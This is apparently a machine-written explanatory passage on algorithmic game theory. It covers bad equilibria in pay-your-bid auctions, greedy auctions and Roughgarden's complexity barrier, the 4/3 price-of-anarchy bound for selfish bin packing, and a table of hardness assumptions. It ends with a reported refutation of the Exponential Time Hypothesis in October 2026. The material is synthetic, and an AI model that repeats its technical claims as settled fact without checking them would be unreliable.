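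Without strong loser-independence, an optimal algorithm can have poor equilibria. Suppose two agents each value *a* and *b* together at 10, a third values *a* alone at 9, and a fourth values *b* alone at 9. The first two bid 10, and the others bid 0. The algorithm gives both goods to one of the first two. Neither of the other agents can profitably outbid 10 alone, so this is an equilibrium with a value of 10, while the optimum is 18. With 100 goods and 100 agents who each value a different good at 9, the same construction gives a ratio of 90.

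The greedy algorithm that divides each bid by the square root of the number of goods has an approximation ratio of √(2m) for m goods, or about 14 for 100 goods. Its pure equilibria are within the same factor of the optimum. In the example with two goods, an agent who wants only *a* can win it by bidding 8, because the bids of 10 for both goods have a priority of 10/√2 ≈ 7.1. The greedy algorithm has a weaker guarantee than the optimal algorithm when bids are honest, but a stronger one when agents are selfish and pay their own bids.

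*Prophet Inequalities Made Easy* (2016) proves a partial converse for agents who either win or lose. If smoothness, a standard method of bounding the price of anarchy, works for an auction where winners pay their bids, then the thresholds cannot be too high compared with the winning bids. The method therefore requires a bound like the one in step 1.

When each agent wants one particular set, it is NP-hard to approximate the best allocation of m goods within a factor slightly below √m. Greedy auctions have a price of anarchy of order √m, so Roughgarden's barrier shows that they are close to the best possible among auctions in which agents can quickly compute a nearly best bid.

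Roughgarden also proves lower bounds that hold even if everyone has unlimited computing time, because beating them would require the agents to exchange too much information. If two sets of goods together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values, selling each good separately to the highest bidder, who pays its bid, has a price of anarchy of 2. In this case, no auction with far fewer possible bids than possible preferences can guarantee a better ratio for approximate equilibria.

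### Why bin packing stops at 4/3

For bin packing, the barrier gives no useful lower bound on the asymptotic price of anarchy. It applies under proportional sharing, because every list has a stable packing and checking stability takes only a few additions. But polynomial-time algorithms can pack long lists with only O(log OPT) extra bins, so the factor below which approximation is hard tends to 1 as OPT grows.

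The lower bound of 4/3, which Wang and Zhang's rule achieves, comes from incentives. Its proof uses a wasteful packing that no item gains by leaving, and assumes nothing about computational hardness. If P = NP, a planner could always find an optimal packing in polynomial time, but the lower bound for selfish items would still be 4/3.

Computational hardness does matter on short lists. Suppose a rule guarantees that a stable packing exists and allows stability to be checked in polynomial time. If every stable packing used two bins whenever two were enough, then for items with a total size of 2, a stable packing with three or more bins would be a short proof that the corresponding PARTITION problem has no solution, and NP would equal coNP. So unless NP = coNP, every such rule has a stable packing with at least three bins for some list that fits into two. P ≠ NP is enough if a polynomial-time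 algorithm can also find a stable packing, as under proportional sharing. But this argument guarantees only one extra bin, which makes little difference on long lists.

### Which hardness assumptions still stand

The results depend on different assumptions. PLS is a class of search problems that includes finding pure equilibria of congestion games, and PPAD is a class that includes finding approximate mixed equilibria. MA is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a fast randomized algorithm can check.

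| Result | Assumption | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No fast algorithm beats the factor ρ in congestion games | P ≠ NP | open |
| Barrier for correlated equilibria | P ≠ NP | open |
| Barrier for pure equilibria in congestion games | NP ≠ coNP, or the weaker NP ⊄ PLS | open |
| Barrier for approximate mixed equilibria | NP ⊄ PPAD | open |
| Greedy auctions are nearly the best possible | coNP ⊄ MA | open |
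| Factor of 2 for separate auctions | none | proved |
| Factor of 4/3 for bin packing | none | proved |

Proving any of the open assumptions would also prove P ≠ NP, because each of them fails if P = NP.

None of these results depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026. An algorithm for 3-SAT decides whether a logical formula made of three-variable clauses can be true. The hypothesis said that for some constant c > 0, every such algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm reduces the exponent to order n · log log n / √(log n). This is eventually smaller than cn for every c > 0, but the running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so the refutation leaves P versus NP open.

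Lower bounds that assumed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) have lost their support, including the claim that finding the largest clique in a network of n points takes exponential time. The new algorithm changes little in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even its faster version amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.
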